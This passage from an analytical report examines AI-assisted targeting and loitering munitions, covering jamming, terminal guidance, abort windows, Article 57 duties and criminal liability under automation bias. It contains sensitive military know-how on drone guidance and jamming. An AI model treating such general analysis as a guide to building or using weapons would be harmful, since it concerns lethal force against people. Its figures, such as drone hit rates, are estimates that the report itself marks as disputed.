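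Accounts of the cause therefore rest on anonymous officials. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, cites sources who said senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. Another official said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

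Bloomberg's reporting in September had a different emphasis. Its sources listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Erfan's headline goes further by naming only AI. EconoTimes also cites Bloomberg for the claim that Maven had recommended the site.

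Both reports could be right. Commanders could have accepted the software's recommendation too readily and also ignored a warning that it was based on old data. In that case, telling them to trust the software less would address the first mistake but not the second.

The school was also a fixed target, not a fleeting one, so planners could have delayed that one strike while somebody looked at a recent picture. If CNN's sources are right, the hurry came from commanders who wanted a long list of targets ready for the opening attack. Minab is therefore better evidence about institutional pressure than about the few minutes available in dynamic targeting.

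### Other explanations for the same deaths

Pressure to approve targets quickly tends to come with other changes that also put civilians at risk. In 2016, as the war against ISIS intensified, new rules let US commanders accept more civilian casualties in some strikes, according to Military Times. Later, the Trump administration often delegated strike approval further down the chain of command. The 2018 Joint Staff review concluded that this delegation was not a major cause of rising casualties, The Soufan Center reports. But if deaths rise after commanders both loosen the rules and speed up approvals, it is impossible to tell from the total alone which change was responsible.

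The same difficulty affects the reports on Iran and Gaza. Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours* notes that Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, promised "no stupid rules of engagement" in the war with Iran. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official, says that leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. Leaders who make that mistake may both rush their staff and accept more civilian deaths. In Gaza, if Abraham's sources are right, the army expected and allowed some of the deaths, so an officer with unlimited time could have approved the same strikes.

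Poor intelligence is another explanation. RAND's researchers found that planners in Raqqa were "starved of local information" and relied on aerial video that couldn't show people in basements. An officer might learn little more from studying such video for an hour than for a minute. Drone shortages also gave teams less footage and less time to study it, so poor intelligence and time pressure often occurred together.

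To isolate the effect of time, researchers would need to compare strikes on similar targets in similar places, under the same rules and with equally good surveillance, but with different amounts of time for review. They would also need records of strikes that harmed nobody and of attacks that operators called off. McNerney and colleagues found that the military's data on civilian harm were incomplete. In one case, an official investigating a reported death had to fly to another country to retrieve a database.

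## Loitering and fire-and-forget munitions in combat

Most of the crews who struck fleeting targets in Iraq, Syria and Kabul used bombs and missiles that left them seconds, at best, to change their minds after release. A loitering munition should give its operator far longer, because it can circle for minutes or hours before it dives. Whether operators can use that time depends largely on their radio link to the weapon, and both armies in Ukraine work hard to cut these links.

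### What the makers advertise

*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogues 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 states have acquired. Three mainly attack radars, eight attack armoured vehicles, and thirteen attack people and unarmoured vehicles.

Most makers of these weapons advertise that a person must approve each target, and most of the weapons reportedly have a "wave-off" function for aborting an attack. The Israeli company Elbit Systems advertises that the operator of its SkyStriker can abort up to two seconds before impact. But all 24 weapons can steer themselves for part of the flight, and at least eight seem to have software that recognises targets. Bode and Watts conclude that some could probably find and attack targets without approval if an army chose to use them that way. They argue that such automated functions already appear to have reduced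 the quality of human control.

A catalogue of features shows what a weapon might do, but not how long an operator looks at the screen. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know which functions armies use. In *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, Watts and Bode (2023) call their entries indicative because they have neither used the weapons nor watched anyone test them. Automatic steering could even improve control by freeing the operator to watch the scene.

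That benefit disappears if the army gives the operator more weapons to watch. The Polish company WB Group claims that one person can control ten of its Warmate munitions at once. If all ten reached their targets within the same minute, the operator would have six seconds for each. An Elbit official described choosing a SkyStriker's target as "really just dragging an icon on the screen". An operator could do that in six seconds, but would have little time to think about what the icon represents.

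Bode and Watts argue more convincingly that the targets have changed. The first loitering munitions attacked air-defence radars. Since the early 2010s, companies have developed smaller munitions for infantry, and 14 of the 24 can carry a fragmentation warhead for use against people. Several makers also advertise their weapons for fighting in towns. A radar signal is a fairly reliable sign of a military target, but the shape of a person or a pickup truck is not, so human approval matters more for the newer weapons.

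### Conflicting accounts of the Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that, a year earlier, forces of Libya's Tripoli government had hunted down retreating soldiers with armed drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Kargu-2 is a seven-kilogram, four-rotor drone made by the Turkish company STM. The panel wrote that users had programmed these weapons to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". Many news organisations presented this as the first time an autonomous weapon had hunted people.

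STM denied this, and its chief executive said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button. But STM had previously advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" and, in a 2018 promotional video, the ability to "autonomously fire-and-forget through entry of the target coordinates". After the UN report, the company stopped calling the drone autonomous. Bode and Watts think STM most likely changed its wording and not the technology.

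The UN panel's evidence is also thin. The passage is one paragraph in a report of more than 500 pages. The panel did not state that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone or that its operators had used an autonomous mode.

Even the claim that the drone needed no link could describe two kinds of attack. The operators may have entered the position of a parked lorry and sent the drone there, much as a crew drops a satellite-guided bomb. STM's old video suggests that kind of attack. Or they may have sent the drone to search an area for anything that matched a target profile, as the panel's phrase "fire, forget and find" suggests. STM had a commercial reason to exaggerate the drone's autonomy before the report and a reason to play it down afterwards, so neither its earlier nor its later marketing is conclusive. The Kargu-2 could probably attack without a link, but nobody has shown publicly that it chose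 its own targets in Libya.

### Loitering munitions in Nagorno-Karabakh

The 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia leaves a similar gap, although both governments and many bystanders published footage of it. Azerbaijan had three Israeli loitering munitions: the SkyStriker, the Orbiter 1K and the Harop. The Harop can home in on a radar signal, but an operator can also choose a target through its camera. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, calls it a human-in-the-loop weapon, while some analysts say it homes in on radars autonomously.

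Both descriptions of the Harop may be right, depending on how its users set it. In one account that Bode and Watts quote, Azerbaijan converted old biplanes to remote control and flew them towards Armenian air defences. When the Armenian crews tracked the biplanes with radar, Harops homed in on the signals. An operator could have approved each of those attacks, but a video of an exploding radar wouldn't show whether one had. Analysts who counted destroyed vehicles from such videos often couldn't even tell which type of munition had hit each vehicle.

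In April 2016 Armenia's defence ministry reported an earlier attack, in which a Harop hit a bus carrying military volunteers and killed seven of them. If the report is right, a human operator probably selected the bus through the camera, because a bus emits no radar signal for the Harop to home in on. What the operator believed about the passengers is unknown.

### What operators see and what they can change

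The table compares the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a drone now used in Ukraine, with two well-known loitering munitions and the older Harpy. The Fourth Law, which makes the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, demonstrated it for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

| Weapon | Operator's view before the attack | What can stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy | None, because it carries no camera | The radar falling silent |
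| Switchblade 300 | Live video | A command from the operator |
| Lancet-3 | Live video | Probably a command from the operator |
| Lupynis-10-TFL-1 | Live video | The pilot, until the drone locks on. After that, it is unclear |

Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy in the 1980s. Before launch, its crew chooses an area up to 200 kilometres away and the radar frequencies to look for. The Harpy can stay in the air for nine hours, and it dives at a radar when it detects a matching signal. If the enemy's radar crew stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off and resumes its search, but the crew that launched it can't call off the attack. The launch crew also can't check whether the radar is beside a hospital, because the Harpy detects only the signal.

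Later versions give operators more control. The company began work on a data link around 2000, and Watts and Bode report that the newer Mini Harpy also has a camera that lets a person direct attacks on targets that emit no signal. It is still unclear whether any army has used the original in combat without human approval of the target.

The American Switchblade 300 fits in a backpack and flies for about 15 minutes. The operator watches its video and selects what the camera should look at, while the onboard computer flies the munition. Once the operator marks a vehicle, the munition follows it if it moves. The maker, AeroVironment, advertises that the operator must confirm the target and can call off the attack. It has also said that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today".

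A Switchblade operator can look at a target for much longer than the missile team at the farm could, but still faces time pressure because the munition can't land and fly again. An operator who is still unsure after 14 minutes has to attack or lose the weapon without using it. After spending most of the flight looking for a target, an operator may find it hard to end it without attacking. No published study seems to have tested how people decide in that last minute.

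Russia's Lancet-3 weighs 12 kilograms and can fly for 40 minutes. Its operator can inspect the target on video before the attack, but the maker, ZALA Aero, also advertises that it can find and strike targets autonomously. Analysts who studied its strikes in Ukraine found that it mostly hit stationary targets. In several Russian videos, soldiers run from the target seconds before impact, presumably because they have heard or seen the munition coming. The operators had no reason to spare these soldiers, but the videos suggest that a Lancet's camera can show people moving around a target very late in the dive, which the operator of a missile with no video link would not see.

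Reports that such weapons use artificial intelligence need careful checking. English-language news stories often stated that the KUB, another ZALA Aero munition, used AI to recognise its targets. Bode and Watts traced the claim to a fact sheet that described a system the company was developing and didn't mention the KUB.

The Lupynis is a small attack drone that a pilot flies by video. During a test in a field outside Kyiv, the pilot selected as the target a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. When a red flash on the screen showed that the drone had locked on, the pilot let go of the control stick. An onboard computer steers for up to the last 500 metres, using software that the company trained on combat footage. The head of the test team told NPR that humans select the target. Dozens of Ukrainian units already use the drone.

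The pilot saw the target before committing to it, unlike an operator who sends a Harpy to search an area. After the lock, though, the drone can work like a fire-and-forget missile. At an assumed 100 kilometres an hour, it would cover 500 metres in 18 seconds. The test had only one car, with no similar vehicles nearby to confuse the software and no bystanders who might have given the pilot a reason to intervene.

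### How jamming removes the operator from the last seconds

A pilot relies on one radio signal to carry commands to the drone and another to carry video back. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so a jammer beside the target has a growing advantage as the drone approaches. Suppose the pilot is eight kilometres from the drone and the jammer is 200 metres from it. With equally powerful transmitters and nothing in the way, the noise reaching the drone is 1,600 times as strong as the commands (8,000/200, squared).

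The video fails differently because its receiver is with the pilot. A jammer must overpower the drone's signal at that receiver, which is easier when the drone is far from the pilot and flying low behind trees or a hill. The pilot therefore tends to lose the video towards the end of the attack, when the camera is close enough to show who is standing beside the vehicle.

If only the video feed fails, the pilot can still steer the drone into a field but won't see anything new that would be a reason to do so. A pilot who loses the command link but still has video may see a child by the vehicle and be unable to steer the drone away.

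Terminal guidance, in which the drone steers itself over the last stretch, removes the need for either signal. Jamming has driven Ukraine towards such drones, according to *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), an article in a Norwegian engineering magazine. Pilots still fly them by hand until software takes over near the target. An analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment told a news channel that Ukraine increasingly uses drones that can finish an attack after jamming has cut the link (24 Канал, *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*, 2026).

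The developers of Russia's Tyuvik attack drone announced mass production in May 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. They say it resists jamming and strikes on its own once an operator has selected the target.

In most of these drones, software replaces the pilot's steering and leaves the choice of target to a person. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) concluded that such systems typically don't find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), an article by the Ukrainian news agency УНН, similarly says that AI cannot yet fully replace the operator. But NPR reports that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, warned that AI might take the lead in battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

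Armies can also keep the operator in control by replacing the radio with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. Jammers can't affect the cable, so the pilot has video and can steer until impact. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026), an article on a military news site, reports that 32% of Ukraine's drones and 24% of Russia's have such cables. If those figures are roughly right, jamming has pushed a large part of both fleets towards cable control. The cable is heavy, limits the drone's range and can snag or break, so an army that wants to strike farther away still has reason to prefer software.

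### How many drones lock on, and how often they hit

Ukraine contracted for nearly two million drones in 2024, of which about 10,000, or 0.5%, had AI guidance, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. Breaking Defense (2025) reports the same share but includes a warning from analyst Kateryna Bondar that the real number may be much higher. Bondar estimated that Ukraine wanted AI guidance in at least half of the drones it bought in 2025.

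That figure was an estimate of a goal, not a count of drones at the front. Bondar also wrote the CSIS report and is a source for both news articles, so the three don't independently confirm one another. One Ukrainian firm, NORDA Dynamics, has reportedly delivered more than 50,000 lock-on modules since then. The numbers have clearly grown, but nobody has published a reliable share for 2026.

Breaking Defense reports that AI-guided drones are three or four times as likely to hit as drones that a pilot steers throughout. If a piloted drone hits 20% of the time, an AI-guided one would hit 60% to 80% of the time. The Bumblebee, an AI-guided drone from a company founded by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, reportedly makes a direct hit in more than 70% of attacks.

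The comparison may not be fair, because units may give their scarce AI-guided drones to their best pilots or save them for easier targets. The article's arithmetic also overstates the gain. It predicts "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power" if half the fleet had AI guidance. But if half the drones hit three or four times as often and the rest stay the same, the fleet hits only 2 to 2.5 times as often.

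The technology has also changed so quickly that older figures are unreliable. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* warns that the drones "can't hit moving trucks yet", but the Lupynis followed a moving car in October 2026. Although one car on an empty road is an easier target than a truck in traffic, the older statement no longer holds in general.

The more serious problem for civilians is that hit rates include strikes on the wrong target. If a drone locks on to a farmer's lorry and destroys it, that counts as a hit. If guidance triples the hit rate and pilots choose the wrong vehicle as often as before, they will destroy three times as many wrong vehicles. Terminal guidance prevents misses, including those that would have harmed people nearby, but it can't correct a pilot's mistaken choice of target.

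It might also make such mistakes more likely if pilots come to depend on the software to find targets. In Мартищенко's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a report for Radio Free Europe's Ukrainian service, a Ukrainian user praises this ability and says you may not even see the target, while the AI detects it from a kilometre away and draws a box around it. A pilot who can't see the target has nothing to check the box against. The cadets at West Point were in a similar position when the researchers hid part of the aircraft.

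Defenders who can't jam a drone can try to deceive it with dummy vehicles, a tactic that LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) discusses. A pilot with a working link might recognise a dummy at close range and turn away, but a drone without a link will probably destroy any dummy it has locked on to.

### Whether the pilot can still abort

Much less is publicly known about aborting an attack after lock-on. A pilot with a working link could in principle retake control if the maker has allowed for it, but no abort command can reach a drone that has lost its link. The drones that the regiment's analyst praised for finishing an attack under jamming therefore have no abort window during those attacks, even if their makers advertise one.

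The loss is small if the drone locks on late. At the earlier rate of one arrival every twenty minutes, the chance that somebody enters the target area during an 18-second approach is about 1.5%. But jamming gives engineers a reason to hand over control sooner, and NORDA's modules reportedly lock on from as far as 2,000 metres. At the same speed, an approach from that distance takes 72 seconds, which raises the chance to nearly 6%. The pilot also chooses the target from four times as far away, where it looks smaller and people beside it are harder to see.

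Published combat footage can't show how often pilots abort attacks, because armies choose what to release. Suppose a unit makes 100 attacks, of which 40 hit, 50 miss and 10 are aborted by the pilot. If it posts 20 of the hits and one of the misses, viewers see a success rate of about 95% and no aborted attacks. Armies have little reason to publish footage of a drone flying harmlessly into a field, though it may be better evidence of human control than footage of a burning tank.

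No public dataset records aborted attacks by loitering munitions or lock-on drones. A simple count would be hard to interpret, because a unit that rarely aborts may choose its targets well or may never notice its mistakes. Analysts would also need to know when the pilot locked on, whether the link was working, what the video then showed and whether anyone tried to stop the attack. The armies may have some of this in their flight logs, but they haven't released it.

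### Brimstone and missiles that crews can steer away

Jamming has pushed drone forces towards weapons that need no link, but Britain's Royal Air Force once moved in the opposite direction with the Brimstone missile. It ordered Brimstone in the 1990s to destroy columns of tanks, and the missile entered service in 2005. The missile scans the ground with a small radar in its nose and compares the echoes with those of armoured vehicles. The crew can fire at an area and set where the missile starts and stops searching. If it finds no match, it destroys itself. The crew does nothing after launch, which suited a war in which a jet would have had to attack many tanks quickly and escape.

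In Afghanistan, British crews were often looking for a particular pickup truck or motorcycle near a village. The missile's radar couldn't tell an insurgent's truck from a farmer's, and the rules of engagement required a person to guide the weapon to the chosen target. So in 2008 the air force began converting several hundred missiles to a dual-mode version with an added laser seeker. In laser mode, somebody shines a laser at the target and the missile steers towards the reflected light.

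Concern about civilians was one reason for the change, but probably not the only one. The laser made the missile easier to control, and it also let crews attack targets that didn't look like tanks on radar.

The air force kept the radar-guided mode for places where it trusted the target profile. In September 2011 British jets fired about two dozen radar-guided Brimstones in a single attack on Libyan armoured vehicles near the desert town of Sebha. A profile could be good enough for a group of armoured vehicles in open desert even if it was too crude for an Afghan village. A crew's control over the same missile can therefore vary greatly depending on the mode they choose.

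Laser guidance also lets a crew divert a missile after launch. If a child runs towards the target vehicle, the crew can move the laser spot to an empty field, and the missile will follow it. American crews call this "shifting cold". A crew cannot do this with a radar-guided Brimstone, because moving the aircraft's camera or laser has no effect on it.

A steerable missile still needs time to turn. In the attack on the farm, it would have been no safer than a fire-and-forget one for anyone who appeared in the last 14 seconds. In Kabul, the warning about children also came too late for the crew to steer the missile away.

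Steering also requires an unbroken view of both the target and a safe place to send the missile, and a crowded street may have no such place. Smoke, dust or cloud can block the laser. Radio jamming doesn't affect the beam, so a crew aboard the aircraft can still move the spot, but a distant drone crew needs a working link to do so. An aircraft that keeps a laser on its target throughout the missile's flight must stay within sight of the target, and perhaps within range of its defences. Avoiding that danger was one of the main reasons air forces wanted fire-and-forget missiles.

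## What the law asks of an operator with seconds to decide

A crew guiding a Brimstone by laser may have a legal duty to steer it away from a child who runs towards the target. Lawyers disagree about whether a crew that has fired the radar-guided version has fewer duties, or should have considered that risk before choosing the weapon.

### Duties before and during an attack

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. They must not launch an attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guides to the laws of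 war, explains that these duties continue once the fighting starts. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the expected harm is excessive.

Under two other articles, attackers who are unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one, and if they are unsure whether an object normally used by civilians, such as a house or school, is serving the enemy, they must presume it is not. In the attack on the farm, these presumptions clearly covered the driver and the farmhouse. The duty to verify covered the lorry too, but it is less clear that the presumptions did, because the analyst misidentified the object itself rather than misjudging how a civilian vehicle was being used.

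The protocol gives no figure for how much doubt is enough. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says attackers must assess whether the situation offers "sufficient indicators to warrant an attack". When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption about people applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops.

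The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol. Much of Article 57 still binds them as customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they accept them as obligatory. The Pentagon long denied that the presumption of civilian status was one of those rules. In 2023 it changed its manual, under which commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

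### What "feasible" and "reasonable" mean

Britain's declaration defines feasible as "practicable or practically possible", taking into account all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. Other states have made similar declarations. Those circumstances include time and danger, so a missile team under shellfire with forty seconds to act doesn't have to check as much as a planning staff with a day.

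Courts then ask what a reasonable person would have concluded from the information available, not what turned out to be true. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied this test in 2003 to Stanislav Galić, a general who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. It asked what "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position could have expected. Lawyers often call this the reasonable commander standard. An honest and reasonable mistake doesn't break the law, so the US Air Force's inspector general could conclude that the Kabul strike, which killed ten civilians, didn't violate the laws of war.

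The standard is hard to apply to advice from a machine. If the reasonable commander is a typical one, the standard allows for automation bias, because typical people follow some wrong advice, as Skitka's students did. If the reasonable commander is an alert officer who knows how often the software fails in that kind of landscape, many ordinary officers would fail to meet the standard, including those whose army never told them the error rate. No international court seems to have decided between these readings in a case about targeting software.

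### Cancelling an attack after release

In the attack on the farm, the operator saw the irrigation pipes 18 seconds before the missile hit. Article 57 requires attackers to cancel an attack once such a mistake "becomes apparent". Read literally, it means the operator broke the law by not cancelling, even though cancelling was impossible.

Britain has declared that the duty to cancel or suspend an attack extends only to people with "the authority and practical possibility" to do so. On this view, the operator of a pure fire-and-forget weapon has no duty to cancel after release, because the operator can no longer stop it. That is fair to the operator, but if the law required nothing more, an army could escape the duty by buying weapons that nobody can stop.

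The other view prevents this because it applies to the choice of weapon, which Article 57 also covers. Suppose the team at the farm has both a fire-and-forget missile and one that it can steer away, and expects people to pass. If the steerable missile would do the job equally well, the team should use it. Choosing the fire-and-forget missile for convenience breaches the duty of precaution at that moment, even if nobody is later hurt.

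The ICRC's reasoning supports this view. The ICRC says users of autonomous weapons must account in advance for "all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes in circumstances" that could occur before the strike. It wrote this about weapons that pick their own targets, and its paper explicitly excludes weapons that only lock on to a target someone has already defined. But its reason is that no human can judge the attack after activation, and likewise nobody can act on a judgement about a fire-and-forget missile after launch.

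The two views are compatible, because one concerns the duty to cancel and the other the duty to choose weapons carefully. How much care the second duty requires is harder to settle. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, yet states don't accept that shelling is unlawful wherever a person might walk past. The duty must therefore depend on what other weapons are available and how likely people are to arrive. The chance that somebody arrives during the missile's flight is 2.6% at the earlier rate of one arrival every twenty minutes, and 23% at one every two minutes. A reasonable commander might accept the lower risk to destroy a real launcher, but would need a much better reason to accept the higher one.

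The two views treat a 1999 bombing very differently. A NATO aircraft launched a guided bomb at a railway bridge near Grdelica in Serbia, and a passenger train reached the bridge just before the bomb hit. The aircraft then launched a second bomb at another part of the bridge, and that bomb also hit the train. At least ten people died. NATO said the crew had seen the train less than a second before the first impact.

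A committee reviewed the strike for the Yugoslav tribunal's prosecutor and found no basis for investigating the first bomb. Its members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless in sending the second, but they recommended that it not be investigated either. The committee concentrated on what the crew could have done in the time available to them. On the second view, investigators should also ask whether the planners had checked when trains were due.

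The duty to cancel an attack arises only when a mistake becomes apparent, and an operator who looks away during the abort window may never notice one. Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians, so a crew that can still steer a weapon probably has to keep watching it. That is almost impossible if an army gives one operator ten munitions arriving in the same minute. A commander who expects jamming shouldn't count on an abort command getting through.

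### Weapons that search for their own targets

The ICRC applies the same duties much more strictly to autonomous weapons. It treats each strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. That person must therefore be satisfied that every possible strike will be lawful, over the whole search area and for as long as the weapon is active. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under tight limits, including limits on the type of target.

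The ICRC would confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank is likely to remain a lawful target between activation and strike, but a civilian bus that may be a lawful target in the morning because it is carrying soldiers could be full of schoolchildren in the afternoon. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people, partly because a soldier can become protected within seconds by surrendering or being wounded. In its example, a sensor might confuse the movements of a soldier laying down a weapon and raising their hands with those of a soldier about to shoot.

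Governments don't have to accept this reading. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. Some also argue that the rules on precautions don't require a human to judge each target, and that a machine could lawfully verify targets if it did so well enough. The ICRC replies that the law places these duties on people, since Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

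### Why nobody may be guilty of a crime

A state can breach Article 57 without anyone committing a crime. To convict a person of a war crime, a prosecutor must also prove what that person knew or intended. *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023) examines how this requirement applies to an operator misled by a machine. In its main example, an armed drone labels a civilian car as an enemy military vehicle. The operator either authorises the attack or, in another version, supervises the drone and fails to stop it.

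The International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge for a conviction. To be guilty of attacking civilians, the operator must have meant to attack them. Judges have sometimes inferred this intent from how indiscriminate an attack was, but the defendant must at least have known that civilians were there. An operator who believed the label did not know that. Awareness of a risk isn't enough. In 2009, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba, the court's judges held that a defendant must have been close to certain of the consequence.

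A second crime, causing clearly excessive civilian harm, doesn't require the attacker to aim at civilians, but the prosecutor must show that the defendant knew the harm would be clearly excessive. A footnote to the court's definitions of crimes requires the defendant to have personally made that judgement, and an operator who left the estimate to software probably didn't.

The defence of mistake of fact leads to the same result. A mistake excuses the defendant if it means they lacked the required intent or knowledge. The mistake must be honest, as those caused by automation bias tend to be, but it doesn't have to be reasonable. Judges may still suspect that a very unreasonable mistake is a lie.

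Other courts and national laws can use lower standards. *Recklessness* means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and the Yugoslav tribunal accepted it for attacks on civilians. *Negligence* means failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. The table applies Coco's analysis to an operator who fires at the farmer's lorry.

| What the operator believed | Intent and knowledge | Recklessness | Negligence |
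|---|---|---|---|
| It was a farmer's lorry | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| It might well be a farmer's lorry | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty | Probably guilty |
| It was a launcher, though a careful operator would have doubted it | Not guilty | Not guilty | Probably guilty |
| It was a launcher, and a careful operator would have agreed | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

Automation bias typically puts an operator in the third row, where only a negligence standard leads to a conviction. Under a recklessness standard, this has the perverse effect that an operator who notices a reason for doubt and fires anyway risks prison, while one who never thinks about it does not.

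The legal scholar McFarland has proposed treating "wilful blindness" as knowledge, which would cover an operator who strongly suspected the truth and avoided checking so they could later deny knowing it. Coco notes that the International Criminal Court has never endorsed this reading, and doubts that wilful blindness would prove intent. The proposal also wouldn't cover most cases of automation bias, because a biased operator believes the machine and isn't avoiding the truth.

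Coco's reading of the court's rules is convincing, but the problem it describes is older than targeting software. A gunner who fires because he relied on a mistaken human spotter is equally innocent. The difference is that prosecutors can question a spotter, and convict one who lied, but can't question or convict a program.

Coco suggests that lawmakers consider an offence based on negligence, or even one that requires no proof of fault, with lighter sentences than for deliberate crimes. The threat of punishment might make operators more careful, but the evidence is mixed. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect in Mosier and Skitka's simulator study, while accountability reduced automation bias in a later experiment that Coco cites. Such an offence could also punish the wrong person. At the farm, liability would fall on the operator, although others had made and approved the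 identification.

### Commanders and states

Commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, even if they didn't know about them but should have. Coco points out that this usually requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. If the operator made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a forbidden act should be enough, whether or not anyone is guilty of it, but courts have not adopted their view.

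A stronger reply is based on the commander's own decisions. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, apply it to reports that Israel used the Lavender system in Gaza knowing that about 10% of its identifications were wrong. They argue that accepting such an error rate means accepting the "virtual certainty" of attacking people who are not lawful targets, and that individuals could be criminally responsible for doing so.

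The chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of targets. If each approval has a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, a commander who has fifty names approved faces a 99.5% chance that at least one is wrong (1 − 0.9^50). The commander can therefore be almost certain that a mistake will occur, even though the officer approving any one name cannot.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, Amoroso and colleagues treat the 10% figure as known, although it rests on a disputed account. Second, a commander knows only that some attacks will go wrong, not which ones, and the same is true in any long campaign run by human analysts. A court would have to decide whether knowing about errors across a campaign amounts to intending to attack civilians in any one strike.

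States are easier to hold responsible in principle, because nobody has to prove an individual's guilt. Under Article 91 of the protocol, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. In practice, few courts can hear such claims, and states often pay without admitting legal liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Iran Air 655. Lawyers also dispute whether a state can excuse itself by showing it made an honest mistake.

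### Human control over software that only advises

Campaigners have long demanded "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. In 2013, the British group Article 36 used the idea to distinguish real control from a person pressing a button without the information or time to judge. Amoroso and colleagues want to extend the demand to decision-support systems, which the ICRC's paper leaves out. These systems may seem to meet it already, because a person always makes the final decision.

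Amoroso and colleagues give the human three roles: catching the machine's failures, answering for the result, and making the moral choice. They argue that a person who lacks the time or freedom to disagree with the machine can't catch its failures. They also describe an incentive to agree, because an officer who wrongly overrides the software takes the blame personally, while one who follows its bad advice can blame the software.

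They distinguish two kinds of time shortage, inherent and induced. An inherent shortage comes from the situation itself, such as a nuclear attack, where less than thirty minutes typically pass between launch and impact. Somebody has to check whether an AI warning is right, and this can use up the time gained by detecting a launch sooner. If software saves three minutes and the extra checking takes four, leaders have a minute less to decide. An induced shortage arises when commanders press their staff to keep pace with the machine. Amoroso and colleagues see this in the reports from Gaza, where one source said officers were judged by how many targets they generated.

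Under the proposed standard, the people deciding must be able to judge whether the software's factual claims are true, consider its recommendations properly, estimate the consequences of following them, and reject bad advice. The attack on the farm would fail this test. Although three people took part, the operator had no real means of checking the label, and the officer apparently checked everything except the label.

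The case for the standard is strongest when commanders cause the hurry. Article 57 already requires them to do everything feasible to verify targets, and a commander who sets a quota can't easily use the resulting rush as an excuse. If, within about a month, the Israeli army could have had analysts properly examine the names Lavender reportedly flagged, a twenty-second check of each was not everything feasible. An army could answer that feasibility includes military considerations and that a month's delay has disadvantages. That answer is much weaker for a single fixed target such as the school in Minab.

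The standard is harder to apply when time is inherently short. A Patriot crew with a minute to decide can't carefully weigh a computer's classification. No army would accept a rule that barred the crew from defending itself for that reason, so the standard can require only what the time allows, which is what "feasible" already means.

Amoroso and colleagues base their claim that officers defer to software mostly on general psychology and press interviews. In the experiment with a replica targeting system, the Israeli personnel were, if anything, reluctant to trust the software. But the argument for extending human control doesn't depend on automation bias, because an officer who distrusts the software and has twenty seconds still can't find out whether it is wrong.

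### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The best-known national rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It is a policy, not a law, so the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress or other states.

The directive doesn't define "appropriate". American diplomats have explained that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgement doesn't require manual control. A commander may exercise judgement by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon. This flexibility lets one rule cover both a ship's missile defences and a searching munition, but also makes it hard to say what would break the rule.

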